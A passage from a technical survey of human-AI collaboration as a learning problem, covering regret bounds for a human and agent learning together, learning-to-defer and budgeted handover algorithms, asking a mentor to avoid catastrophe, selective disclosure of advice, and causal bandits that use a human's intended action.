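The condition holds if a fixed rule assigns each case to one party. In an invented example, a hospital doctor decides for children, who are 30 per cent of the patients, and follows the agent's recommendations for adults. Each party has two policies, one better than the other.

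| | Doctor averages 0.9 on children | Doctor averages 0.6 on children |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent averages 0.8 on adults** | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| **Agent averages 0.7 on adults** | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The agent's better policy is ahead by 0.07 in both columns, and the doctor's is ahead by 0.09 in both rows. No patient's outcome depends on both policies, so neither party has to know what the other is doing. The rule that assigns cases can use the human's context or the agent's, and Bordt and von Luxburg's proof works even if the rule assigns them by tossing a coin.

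The condition can fail if the doctor is still learning which cases to leave to the agent. Suppose half the patients are children, and the doctor averages 0.7 on each group. The agent has two policies. One is tuned to children and averages 0.9 on them and 0.5 on adults. The other is tuned to adults and averages 1.0 on them and 0.5 on children.

| | Doctor leaves children to the agent | Doctor leaves adults to the agent |
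|---|---|---|
| **Agent tuned to children** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Agent tuned to adults** | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Now the agent's better policy depends on which patients it gets. Once the parties have settled on the top left cell, the reward falls from 0.80 to 0.60 if either switches alone. Two separate learners could stay there because each has chosen its best policy given the other's, and they would lose 0.05 a round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. Some lists would satisfy the condition even with a changing rule, but this is not guaranteed.

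A fixed rule also limits what the pair can achieve. In the game with two numbers, the best fixed rule based on one party's number earns 0.75 a round, because only one party decides in each case. If the agent reports its number and the human compares it with hers, they earn 1. The regret bound doesn't include this loss of 0.25 a round, because it compares the parties only with other pairs of policies that obey the same rule. Policy space independence makes learning fast partly because it excludes cases in which one party's information changes how the other should use its own.

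The number of possible recommendations also matters. The hard examples behind the lower bound satisfy policy space independence, because a human with a single policy can't change the ranking of the agent's policies. But they have 100 possible recommendations ($|\mathcal{M}| = 100$), so the bound is again 6,070. Deferral algorithms usually avoid both problems, because they treat the human as fixed and add only one recommendation, "you decide", to the list of actions.

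So a designer has to weigh how much a recommendation can convey against how quickly the human and the agent can learn to use it. A highlighted image can give the doctor more information than a yes or no, but learning to use it takes longer because there are vastly more possible images.

The last column of this table gives the number of rounds after which each bound falls to 5 per cent of the rounds played.

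| | Regret bound for 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed for 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No private information or opacity | 607 | 15,000 |
| Separate learning under policy space independence, two recommendations | 858 | 29,000 |
| P2-EXP4 | 6,070 | 1.5 million |
| Trial of every pair (constants aside) | 10,000 | 4 million |

### Recommending one of two treatments

Many real systems recommend one of two options, such as to grant or refuse a loan, and a person reviews the recommendation. There are only two possible recommendations, as in the second row of the table, but the reviewer is also learning when to override, so policy space independence may not hold. If either party has only one policy, the regret is at most about 429. If both have 100, the best bound that Bordt and von Luxburg can offer is P2-EXP4's 6,070, and that requires the reviewer to choose the agent's policy. They conjecture that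 treatment recommendations really are this hard, and that with $N_1 = N_2$ the worst-case regret is at least

$$c\sqrt{T N_1 \ln N_1}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. This would match P2-EXP4's bound except for the constant.

They describe what they believe is the worst-case problem. In each round, a random one of the two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Each party has one special policy. The average reward is $0.5 + \Delta$ if both use their special policies and 0.5 otherwise, so a party gets no sign that its special policy is better unless the other party is also using its own. If each party has 100 policies and $\Delta$ is 0.1, only one of the 10,000 possible pairs is better than guessing, with an average reward of 0.6.

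Suppose both parties start by choosing policies at random. The agent's special policy is paired with the human's in one round out of 100, so its average advantage is $0.1/100 = 0.001$. With rewards of 0 or 1, the agent needs on the order of a million observations to detect an advantage this small, compared with about a hundred for an advantage of 0.1. This explains why the beginning is slow, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. As one party starts to favour its special policy, the other's evidence becomes stronger, and a better method than independent random choice might speed this up.

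As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample. Recent work on cooperating learners makes different assumptions. In *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (2025), each player's action affects the reward directly, and players might be unable to see each other's actions or rewards. No player is an adviser who influences the outcome only through a message.

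The assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues is closer, but there the human sends the signal and the assistant responds. The human knows her own preference in each round, so she can calculate what any other pair of actions would have earned. Bordt and von Luxburg's agent can't do this, which helps explain why the human and assistant can learn efficiently even though the assistant has an enormous number of possible policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave the case in which the assistant also has private information to future work.

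### Real people and ordinary problems

No doctor keeps a table of 10,000 weights, so these results may not apply well to people. Bordt and von Luxburg agree that a human could not carry out the updates in P2-EXP4 or any other bandit algorithm. They reply that their results describe two perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power, and that people with limited powers can't in general do better. This is a good defence of the lower bound but not of the upper bounds, which are guaranteed only for parties who follow the algorithms exactly. They add that "the human" can stand for a whole profession, whose members learn from one another how to read a program's advice. A million rounds is more plausible for a profession than for one person, but a profession is even less likely to follow a single algorithm.

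Other researchers have modelled human learning with weaker assumptions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers a human who is still learning what she likes and may learn badly. A robot intercepts her choice in each round and can replace it. The paper argues that the pair can outperform the human alone if the robot models how she learns.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the human's understanding of a piece of information approaches the truth as she uses it more often. The agent chooses which medical tests a doctor should look at, and she predicts the patient's risk from them. In the paper's example, she greatly overestimates the importance of the most informative of three tests. Her first prediction has an average squared error of 0.2525 if she sees all three, compared with 0.0925 if the agent leaves that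 test out. If she learns a test's true importance after using it once, her later errors drop to zero with all three tests but remain at 0.09 without the most informative one. Showing her all three therefore gives a lower total error only over three or more patients.

They also prove that the agent can do as well as possible by choosing one set of tests and showing it to her every time. The more weight the agent gives to future patients, the more informative that set becomes. However, to avoid modelling the doctor with a bandit algorithm, they have to make her much less opaque to the agent. For most of the analysis, they assume that it knows how the tests actually relate to the risk, what she believes about them and how fast she learns. The agent can therefore predict how she will respond to its advice, which removes the central problem in Bordt and von Luxburg's model.

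The worst cases may be too contrived to matter in practice. Real doctors don't consult a private row of random digits, and a display that works well for one patient probably works well for similar patients. Bordt and von Luxburg accept that a problem can be much easier than the worst case, and they give policy space independence as an example of a helpful assumption. They conclude from the lower bound that a designer needs good prior knowledge of how people and programs work well together on a given task, because trial and error on a long list of policies will be too slow. They leave open whether an assumption weaker than policy space independence would also make learning efficient.

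Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, have since found such an assumption for a related problem. A human makes yes-or-no decisions based on her own confidence that the answer is yes and the confidence of a fixed agent. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ levels of human confidence and $|\mathcal{B}|$ levels of agent confidence, the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{B}|\,T}$, because each combination could need its own decision. The assumption is that the two are aligned, meaning that the chance of a yes never falls when either confidence rises. For each level of her own confidence, she then has to learn only how confident the agent must be before she should say yes. This reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\, T \log T}$, which doesn't depend on the number of agent levels. With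 five human levels, 100 agent levels and 10,000 rounds, the two expressions are about 2,240 and 680, ignoring constants.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on data from two experiments with people whose confidence was not perfectly aligned with the agent's. A simulated learner that assumed perfect alignment could still have lower regret than one that assumed nothing, if a weaker form of alignment held. Their problem is easier than Bordt and von Luxburg's because the agent never changes and the human finds out afterwards what reward the other decision would have brought. For example, a doctor might start antibiotics at once and learn later from a laboratory culture whether they were the right ones.

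The bandit model assumes that she never finds this out, so she has to experiment, which can be unacceptable in medicine. P2-EXP4 draws both the agent's policy and the patient's treatment at random. Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that such exploration is often possible only in controlled studies before a system goes into use. They regard learning in every round as the theoretical limit of a slower process, in which developers train a program, test it with people, collect more data and train it again. A lower bound for learning in every round also applies to the slower process, but P2-EXP4's guarantee requires a human who can switch the agent's policy before every case.

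## Learning from outcomes which party should decide

A doctor who judges every case with an agent's advice may need a very long time to learn how useful that advice is. In many simpler systems, the agent either decides a case itself or hands it to a human, who decides alone. A learning-to-defer algorithm uses data to choose which cases to hand over. It treats the human's way of deciding as fixed and estimates only how well she decides, so policy space independence holds automatically.

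### Handing over as one more action

Let $\hat r_A(x)$ and $\hat r_H(x)$ be the estimated rewards in context $x$ if the agent or the human decides, and let $c$ be the cost of the human's time. The agent should hand the case over if

$$\hat r_H(x) - c > \hat r_A(x).$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent reads medical scans and can hand any of them to a doctor. A correct reading scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with 0.05 deducted for the doctor's time whenever the agent hands over a scan. 70 per cent of the scans are clear.

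| | Agent's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy less her cost | Who should read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Agent |
| Blurred scan | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Doctor |

The average reward per scan under this split is $0.7 \cdot 0.95 + 0.3 \cdot 0.80 = 0.905$, compared with 0.875 for the agent alone and 0.856 for the doctor alone. The agent's uncertainty isn't enough to determine who should decide. If the doctor were right about only 72 per cent of blurred scans, the agent should decide those itself, however unsure it was.

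If nobody knows these numbers in advance, a contextual bandit can learn them by treating "let the doctor read it" as one more action.

### A party that never decides is never evaluated

Under bandit feedback, the algorithm gets no data on how the party it didn't choose would have done. Suppose it always picks the party with the higher average so far, and the doctor misreads the first blurred scan she gets, which happens with probability 15 per cent. Her average for blurred scans is now 0. Once the agent has read one correctly, its average stays above 0, so the algorithm never gives the doctor another blurred scan, however much more data it collects. It loses an average of 0.10 on each of these scans.

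When an estimate is too high, the algorithm acts on it and the results correct it. The usual remedy is therefore to be optimistic and compare the highest rewards still plausible for each party. A doctor who has misread one scan could still be very good, so the algorithm assigns her more scans until the data rule that out.

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) points out that part of the missing information is sometimes available. An investment firm can let a human choose a portfolio and later use market prices to work out what the agent's portfolio would have earned. A content moderator who removes a post usually can't find out what would have happened if it had stayed up. Even the investment firm learns about the human only by using her time.

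Earlier learning-to-defer systems mostly avoided the problem of partial feedback by training the agent and the handover rule together on large datasets that experts had already labelled. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) addressed it with counterfactual risk minimisation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done.

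### A limited budget of human decisions

Reid and colleagues consider an agent that is already trained and can't be retrained, though the cases it receives may change. Their bandit either uses the agent's decision or requests the human's at a cost. That cost varies from case to case, and the total over $T$ rounds must stay within a budget $B$. They describe their model as the first to include a human expert in this kind of budgeted online learning.

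The algorithm starts with a short phase of random choices. After that, it hands a case over if

$$\hat r_H(x) - \lambda_t\, \hat c(x) > \hat r_A(x), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{T}{B}\,\gamma_t,$$

where the rewards are the highest plausible values and $\hat c(x)$ is the lowest plausible cost. The multiplier $\lambda_t$ acts as a price on human time. The number $\gamma_t$ starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. It rises after a round that used more than the average allowance of $B/T$ and falls after one that used less. With a budget of $T/4$, the price starts at 2, so a case that would use 0.1 units of human time goes to her only if she is expected to do better by more than 0.2.

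The guarantee assumes that rewards and costs depend on a weighted sum of $d$ features of the case. Regret relative to the best fixed rule that keeps to the budget on average then grows like $d\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithms and a factor that increases as the budget shrinks. No algorithm can do much better, even without a budget. The guarantee also requires a budget $B$ larger than about $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$. With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, this is about 4,500, enough to hand over 45 per cent of the cases at the maximum cost of 1. The formula ignores constants and may be too cautious. In one simulation with 20 features and 50,000 rounds, regret still grew more slowly than the number of rounds with only about half the budget the formula gives.

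Reid and colleagues also replayed decisions that people had made in earlier studies. In one study, 396 participants each solved ten puzzles that involved packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The agent was a simple procedure that did about as well as the participants on average, but it did well on different puzzles. With an unlimited budget, the algorithm earned clearly more than either party alone. Its regret grew roughly like $T^{2/3}$, faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because harder puzzles also give noisier results. With a budget of a half or a quarter of $T$, regret was substantially higher because the algorithm had fewer chances to learn which puzzles people do well on.

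The second dataset contained about 29,000 classifications of distorted images by 145 people. The algorithm did worst with the weaker of two image classifiers and the smallest budget. People often beat that classifier, so the best strategy was to give them as many images as possible, but the algorithm couldn't predict which images would take them a long time.

These runs all assumed that the algorithm could score the agent's answer even when it used the human's. A separate comparison tested true bandit feedback, where the algorithm sees only the score of the answer it used. This restriction made little difference, and on the puzzles one version did slightly better with it. The result suggests that always seeing the agent's score helps only a little when the human is harder to learn about.

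### Asking instead of exploring

Reid and colleagues' agent never changes, so the only thing to explore is who should decide. An agent that is also learning which treatment or manoeuvre to choose has to try some bad ones. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) lets such an agent ask a human expert instead of trying an action whose reward is too uncertain.

MixUCB keeps a set of all the reward functions that still fit the data. In each round:

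1. It finds the action with the highest plausible reward.
2. It calculates the width $w$ of the range between that action's highest and lowest plausible rewards.
3. If $w$ is below a threshold $\Delta$, it takes the action and observes the reward.
4. Otherwise it hands the round over. The expert chooses and takes an action, and the algorithm discards reward functions that don't fit her choice.

The last step assumes that the expert is more likely to choose better actions. She picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha f(x,a)}$, where $f(x,a)$ is the action's true expected reward and $\alpha$ measures how reliable she is. If she chooses between two actions with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, she picks the better one 62 per cent of the time when $\alpha$ is 1 and 92 per cent when $\alpha$ is 5.

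If the true reward function is in the set, the agent never takes an action of its own that is more than $\Delta$ worse than the best one. This is because the best action is worth at most the highest plausible reward of the chosen action, and the chosen action is worth at least its own lowest plausible reward. These two rewards differ by $w$, which is less than $\Delta$.

For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, Su and colleagues prove that the number of requests is at most of order $d^2 \log T / \Delta^2$. The requests therefore become rare over time, although halving $\Delta$ quadruples the bound. The agent can learn enough from the expert's choices alone, so the bound holds even if it never sees how they turned out, as when a doctor takes over a patient and the agent loses track of the case. If the agent didn't learn from these choices, its uncertainty might never shrink and it could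 keep asking forever.

Whether this earns more reward than ordinary exploration depends on the expert. Let $c$ be the average reward lost when she decides, including any penalty for using her time. With the best choice of $\Delta$, the regret bound is of order $(c\,d^2 T^2)^{1/3}$, compared with $d\sqrt{T}$ for LinUCB, a standard algorithm that explores on its own. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are equal when $c = 0.1$, with $d = 10$ features and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. With a million rounds and the same $c$ and $d$, the bound is about 21,500 with the expert and 10,000 for LinUCB. Over a long enough period, then, the main reason to ask an imperfect expert is safety.

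The experiments all used simulated experts. In an artificial problem with three actions and an expert with an $\alpha$ of 1, MixUCB stopped querying the expert after about 100 rounds, or after fewer than 30 if it also received the rewards of her actions. Both versions earned less total reward than LinUCB because she often chose badly, but they avoided LinUCB's very low rewards early on. On data about robotic feeding, heart disease and medical images, they did as well as LinUCB or better. Part of this advantage came from the simulated expert in the two medical problems, who always gave the correct answer. The rewards in these datasets also weren't necessarily linear in the features, so the safety guarantee may not apply to them.

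### When a mistake cannot be repaired

An agent that may lose up to $\Delta$ in every round is acceptable if losses only add up. It isn't acceptable if one mistake can end everything. A 0.1 per cent chance of disaster in each round leaves a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore take the payoff $\mu_t$ to be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. The agent's regret is

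$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the policy of a human mentor. The agent never sees a payoff, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened and not how likely it was. All it can learn from is the action the mentor takes when asked.

The agent also needs some basis for deciding when it can act without asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume that reusing the mentor's action from one situation in another adds risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two. They prove that with this assumption alone, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

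The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an $L$ of 1. An agent that asks only a few hundred times must guess in nearly all sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds at most 0.005 per cent to the risk, but half a million of them reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to a few in a million.

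Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm that works if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary online learning. A policy that took 10,000 separate facts to describe would be hard to imitate in any setting. The algorithm keeps weights on candidate policies, as EXP4 does. In a small random fraction of rounds, it asks the mentor and shifts weight to the candidates that agree with her. Her answer tests every candidate at once, which a single reward under bandit feedback can't do. In the other rounds, the algorithm draws a candidate policy and takes the action it proposes if the mentor chose that action in a similar past situation. Otherwise, it asks her.

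The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for a similar situation limits how bad each one can be. If a single number describes each situation and there are a million rounds, the agent asks at random in a tenth of them, and also whenever the nearest comparable situation is more than 0.0001 away. It then makes on the order of 100 mistakes with an added risk of at most 0.0001 each, or 0.01 in total. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large at this scale, so they illustrate the method better than they predict the risk. The regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both go to zero as $T$ grows.

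The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests over a million rounds is about 720,000. The guarantee also only compares the agent with the mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for the task at all if no reliable mentor exists.

So far, an agent could satisfy the guarantee by avoiding disaster without achieving anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world with lasting states. It defines regret by comparing the agent's total reward with the mentor's when each starts from the same state and follows its own path. If the agent crashes a car that the mentor would have kept intact, the reward it loses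 afterwards therefore counts as regret. The paper proves that the average regret per round and the share of rounds with a request for help can both go to zero even if some mistakes are permanent. The theorem doesn't settle Tong's open question about lasting states, because the mentor has no private information.

### Private information that the handover rule can't use

A handover rule chooses who decides based on the agent's context, so it can't depend on anything that only the human observes. Her private information still has some influence, because it improves her results in the cases she gets. In the original file deletion game, a learner that tried both parties would find that running legacy code earns 1 on average and handing it over earns −0.5. For modern code, the averages are 0 and 2.5. The learner would arrive at the best joint rule, which is to run legacy code and hand over modern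 code, without knowing that operating systems have versions.

The agent can't learn when the doctor's information matters in a particular case. Suppose that for one clear scan in ten, the patient's history, which only the doctor has, points to a condition that the agent tends to miss. The agent is right on 59 per cent of these scans and 99 per cent of the other clear ones, which gives the same average of 0.95 as before. The doctor is right on 93 per cent of both kinds. Handing over only the scans where the history points to the condition would gain $0.93 - 0.05 - 0.59 = 0.29$ on each, but the agent can't distinguish them from other clear scans. It keeps them all, and would still do so after a million rounds. Its regret is still close to zero, because the benchmark contains only rules that use the agent's context.

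More information about the human doesn't necessarily help. Reid and colleagues' algorithm received each participant's average score so far, which can distinguish good participants from bad ones but can't show what a participant has noticed about the current case.

MixUCB and the mentor algorithms also assume that the human responds to the same context as the agent. This is a problem if the mentor uses private information too, because she may want different actions in two cases that look identical to the agent. If the agent asked her last week about a patient with an ordinary history, and today's patient has a similar scan but an unusual history that only she knows about, the agent will treat the scan as familiar and won't ask. It asks less often as its own observations become familiar, whether or not it has learned anything about hers.

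### Leaving the decision with the human

One response is to let the human decide every case and to learn when the agent's information would help her. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, published in September 2026, call this selective disclosure. Let $r_0(x)$ be the average loss when people judge a case like $x$ without the extra information, such as the agent's prediction, and $r_1(x)$ the average loss with it. The value of the information is

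$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x).$$

If the system can show the information in at most 30 per cent of cases, the best policy is to show it in the 30 per cent where showing it has the highest value, leaving out any where that value is negative.

The value of advice can be negative because advice can mislead people. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate this value separately for each possible answer. In an invented example, advice reduces the share of fraudulent emails people misjudge from 50 to 20 per cent but raises the share of legitimate emails they misjudge from 5 to 15 per cent. Advice then lowers the error rate from 23 to 17 per cent for an email with a 40 per cent chance of being fraudulent, but raises it from 9.5 to 15.5 per cent for an email with a 10 per cent chance.

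On a set of real emails, people were right about 79 per cent of the time without advice and 76 per cent with it. Showing advice only where its estimated value was highest, on at most 30 per cent of emails, raised accuracy to about 81 per cent. A rule that showed advice whenever a classifier was uncertain never did better than showing none. For the distorted images, where advice usually helped, accuracy was 77 per cent without advice, 85 per cent with it and 86 per cent under the learned policy. In new tests with 545 people, the policy did better than letting participants choose when to see advice in the image task, but not in the email task.

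The human can now use her private information in every case, even when the agent can't detect that it matters. But the disclosure rule, like a handover rule, depends on what the system can observe about the case, and so on the average value of the advice in similar cases. Giacchetta and colleagues learn the rule from existing data in which different people judged the same cases with and without the information, not as a bandit. A system that had to learn during use would see only one of the two results each time, so it would again have to explore.

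The arrangement also uses human time on every case, and deferral is meant to save that time. In the scan example, suppose the doctor reads every clear scan with the agent's reading in front of her and departs from it only when the history is telling. She is then right on $0.9 \cdot 0.99 + 0.1 \cdot 0.93 = 98.4$ per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent for the agent alone. This is worthwhile if her time on each scan is worth less than 0.034 of a correct reading. If it is worth 0.05, it is better to let the agent read the clear scans alone and accept the mistakes that her knowledge would have prevented.

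## The human's intended action as evidence of what she knows

A handover rule can't use what only the doctor knows about a scan, but her reading of the scan reflects that knowledge. If the agent records her intended answer before anyone acts, it gets evidence about facts it can't observe. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) show in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* that this evidence can help even if she doesn't know what is influencing her, and even if her choices are bad.

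An unobserved confounder is a factor missing from the data that affects both the action a person chooses and its outcome. For example, doctors may prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and would recover without it. Hospital records then make the drug look more effective than it is. A randomised trial avoids this error by assigning the treatment by chance, but it also discards whatever the doctor's choice would have revealed about the patient.

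### The casino

In Bareinboim and colleagues' main example, a casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of whether a gambler is drunk. Without being aware of it, gamblers prefer M1 if they are sober and the lights are not blinking, or if they are drunk and the lights are blinking. Otherwise they prefer M2. The machines can sense both factors and adjust the chance of winning. The bold figures are for the machine the gambler is inclined to play.

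| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **0.10** | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| M2 | 0.50 | **0.10** | **0.20** | 0.40 |

All four columns are equally likely, so the average chance of winning depends on how the gambler picks a machine:

- **She follows her inclination.** She wins $(0.10+0.10+0.20+0.20)/4 = 15$ per cent of the time.
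- **A coin picks the machine.** M1 pays out $(0.10+0.50+0.40+0.20)/4 = 30$ per cent of the time, and so does M2.
- **She notes her inclination and plays the other machine.** She wins $(0.50+0.50+0.40+0.40)/4 = 45$ per cent of the time.

The law in this example requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. Inspectors who send gamblers to random machines find exactly 30 per cent, while ordinary customers win half as often.

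An ordinary bandit algorithm does no better than the inspectors' coin flips. It chooses a machine based on past rewards, so its choice doesn't depend on whether the current gambler is drunk or the lights are blinking. Both machines therefore pay out 30 per cent of the time, and collecting more data won't identify a better one. Watching other gamblers doesn't help either, because those who play M1 and those who play M2 both win 15 per cent of the time.

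The agent can tell from the gambler's inclination which machine is worse for her, though not whether she is drunk. Knowing the worse machine is enough here, since an agent that could see both hidden factors would also win 45 per cent of the time.

### Intention as a context

Let $X$ be the action the human intends to take and $Y_a$ the reward that action $a$ would bring. An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the action with the highest average reward $\mathbb{E}[Y_a]$ across everyone. Bareinboim and colleagues instead propose to choose

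$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid X = x],$$

the action with the highest average reward among people who intend to do $x$. In the casino, M1 is worth 0.15 and M2 is worth 0.45 to people who intend to play M1.

The second number, the average reward from M2 for people who would have played M1 if left alone, is counterfactual. The casino's ordinary records contain no such cases, because everyone who wanted M1 played M1. The inspectors' trial contains them, but the inspectors didn't record which machine each gambler wanted.

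With only two actions, the two sets of data can be combined. Half of all gamblers intend to play M1 and win 15 per cent of the time on it, and the average for M1 across all gamblers is 30 per cent. So

$$0.30 = 0.5 \cdot 0.15 + 0.5 \cdot \mathbb{E}[Y_{M1} \mid X = M2],$$

which gives 0.45 for the unknown term. With three actions, the same equation would have two unknowns.

The general solution is to interrupt the human just before she acts, record what she was about to do, choose an action at random and record the reward. The agent observes her intention before the action, so it can treat that intention like any other context. It can then estimate the reward from M2 for people who wanted M1 by averaging the rewards from the rounds in which the human wanted M1 and the random choice was M2.

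Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that picks each action with probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. They averaged their results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each and measured regret against a player who can see the hidden factors.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the casino | Regret in a second example |
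|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intention | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses the intention as a context | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also uses records of gamblers who followed their inclination | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first figure is about what we should expect, since the algorithm loses $0.45 - 0.30 = 0.15$ in each of 1,000 rounds, or 150 in total. Using the intention as a plain context removes about 140 of that. The last version removes another 10, because the old records already show how well gamblers do when they follow their inclination, and the algorithm only has to learn what happens when they don't. It also favours whichever action looks better so far more strongly. Most of the improvement therefore comes from recording the intention. The causal analysis explains why that is necessary and which old records the algorithm can safely reuse.

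In the second example, the two usual sources of evidence point to different machines. Gamblers who choose M1 win 40 per cent of the time and those who choose M2 win 15 per cent, but in a randomised trial M1 wins 35 per cent of the time and M2 wins 37.5 per cent. The best policy is again to play whichever machine the gambler did not want, which wins 45 per cent of the time on average.

### When the human can be left out

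In *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making* (2017), Zhang and Bareinboim apply the idea to problems where the state carries over from one decision to the next. They compare two agents, one that replaces the human and one that takes her choice as a suggestion and then decides for itself. They restate the comparison in *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems* (2018) and develop it further in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (2022).

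If both use their best policies, an agent that hears the human's suggestion does at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can ignore the suggestion. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the two do equally well if her choice depends only on things the agent also observes. In that case, the agent that doesn't hear her suggestion could generate one with the same probabilities and respond to that. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding result for bandits, which is that the human can be left out without loss if no hidden factor affects both her choice and the reward.

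This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a bandit with no other context, the gain from knowing her intention is

$$\sum_x P(X=x)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid X=x] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[Y_a].$$

The gain from knowing the human's intention is 0.15 in the casino, but it is zero whenever the same action is best for every intention. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, only the doctor can tell which, and she intends to give a drug to those patients alone. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 for severe cases and from 0.8 to 0.9 for mild ones. The agent can tell from her intention which patients are severely ill, but this doesn't change its decision, because it should give everyone the drug. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore go too far when they call human advice indispensable whenever it carries information about something hidden, since that information must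 also be able to change which action is best.

The condition also concerns the knowledge that affects her choice, which can be much less than all she knows. A doctor may notice that a patient is depressed and still prescribe the guideline treatment. The agent then learns nothing about the depression from her intended prescription, although she could have mentioned it if asked.

### A physician whose advice is useful because it is wrong

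The main example in Zhang and Bareinboim's 2022 paper is a patient who visits a physician regularly. At each visit, the physician and the agent both see whether the patient's corticosteroid level is low or high. Only the physician knows the patient's mood and whether he is wealthy or poor, because privacy rules keep these facts from the agent. Her decision whether to give a drug depends on all three facts. The averages below, calculated from the paper's reward table, are the chances that the patient is healthy after a visit.

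| Corticosteroid level | The physician's choice | Either treatment, chosen without her | The opposite of her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

An agent that replaces her gets the middle column whichever treatment it picks. It can still influence the patient's next corticosteroid level, but this makes little difference. The maximum possible total discounted reward in the simulations was about 100. The total was 19.2 for the physician alone, 49.2 for random treatment, 50.2 for the agent that replaced her, and 79.3 for the agent that was told her choice before deciding.

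These agents had to learn how the treatments worked. In a separate test, an agent that knew this from the start but ignored the physician also did hardly better than random treatment, because it lacked information about the current patient that experience with other patients could not supply. Past records still helped the agent that listened to the physician. With 5,000 records of what happened when she acted on her own choices, it reached its final performance after 2 episodes instead of 25.

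The physician decides nothing in this example, although Zhang and Bareinboim describe the result as a reason to keep humans "in the loop". The agent's best policy is to do the opposite of what she intends at every visit, because her intentions give it information about two facts that it isn't allowed to see. A physician who decided by coin toss would have healthier patients, but that physician's intentions would be useless to the agent.

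So whether a human should decide and whether an agent should listen to her are separate questions. A deferral algorithm would stop sending patients to this physician because she decides badly, and the agent would then lose access to what she knows.

Forming an opinion on every patient takes her time, so Zhang and Bareinboim also tested agents that could consult her only some of the time. Agents limited to at most 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time gained 11, 46 and 88 per cent of the full advantage. The gain is roughly proportional to the limit because her intention adds 0.30 to the chance of health at either corticosteroid level, so the agent has no reason to save its questions for particular patients. If her intention added more at one level, an agent with few questions could gain more by saving them for patients at that level.

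When states last from one visit to the next, the agent may need to consider earlier visits. It needs only the current corticosteroid level and her current intention if mood and wealth are drawn afresh for each visit and don't affect that day's level. But if a bad mood also raised that day's level, how the agent should read her intention could depend on earlier visits, because a high level is weaker evidence of a bad mood when last month's treatment already explains it. The agent would then have to track its beliefs about the hidden factors over time, which makes finding the best policy much harder.

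### Leaving the last step to the human

Sometimes an agent can benefit from the human's private information without hearing her intention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* considers a chain of two decisions in which a hidden factor affects the second decision and the reward. Suppose an agent writes a standing order for a high or low dose of a drug, and a nurse gives the dose. Half the patients are sensitive to the drug, and only the nurse can tell which. She follows the order for normal patients and reverses it for sensitive ones. Normal patients recover only on a high dose, and sensitive patients only on a low one.

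If the agent gives the dose itself, half the patients recover, whichever dose it picks. If it orders a dose and lets the nurse adjust it, everyone recovers when the order is high and nobody does when it is low. The agent does worse by controlling both steps than by ordering a high dose and leaving the second step to the nurse, because her adjustment is the only decision that depends on the hidden fact.

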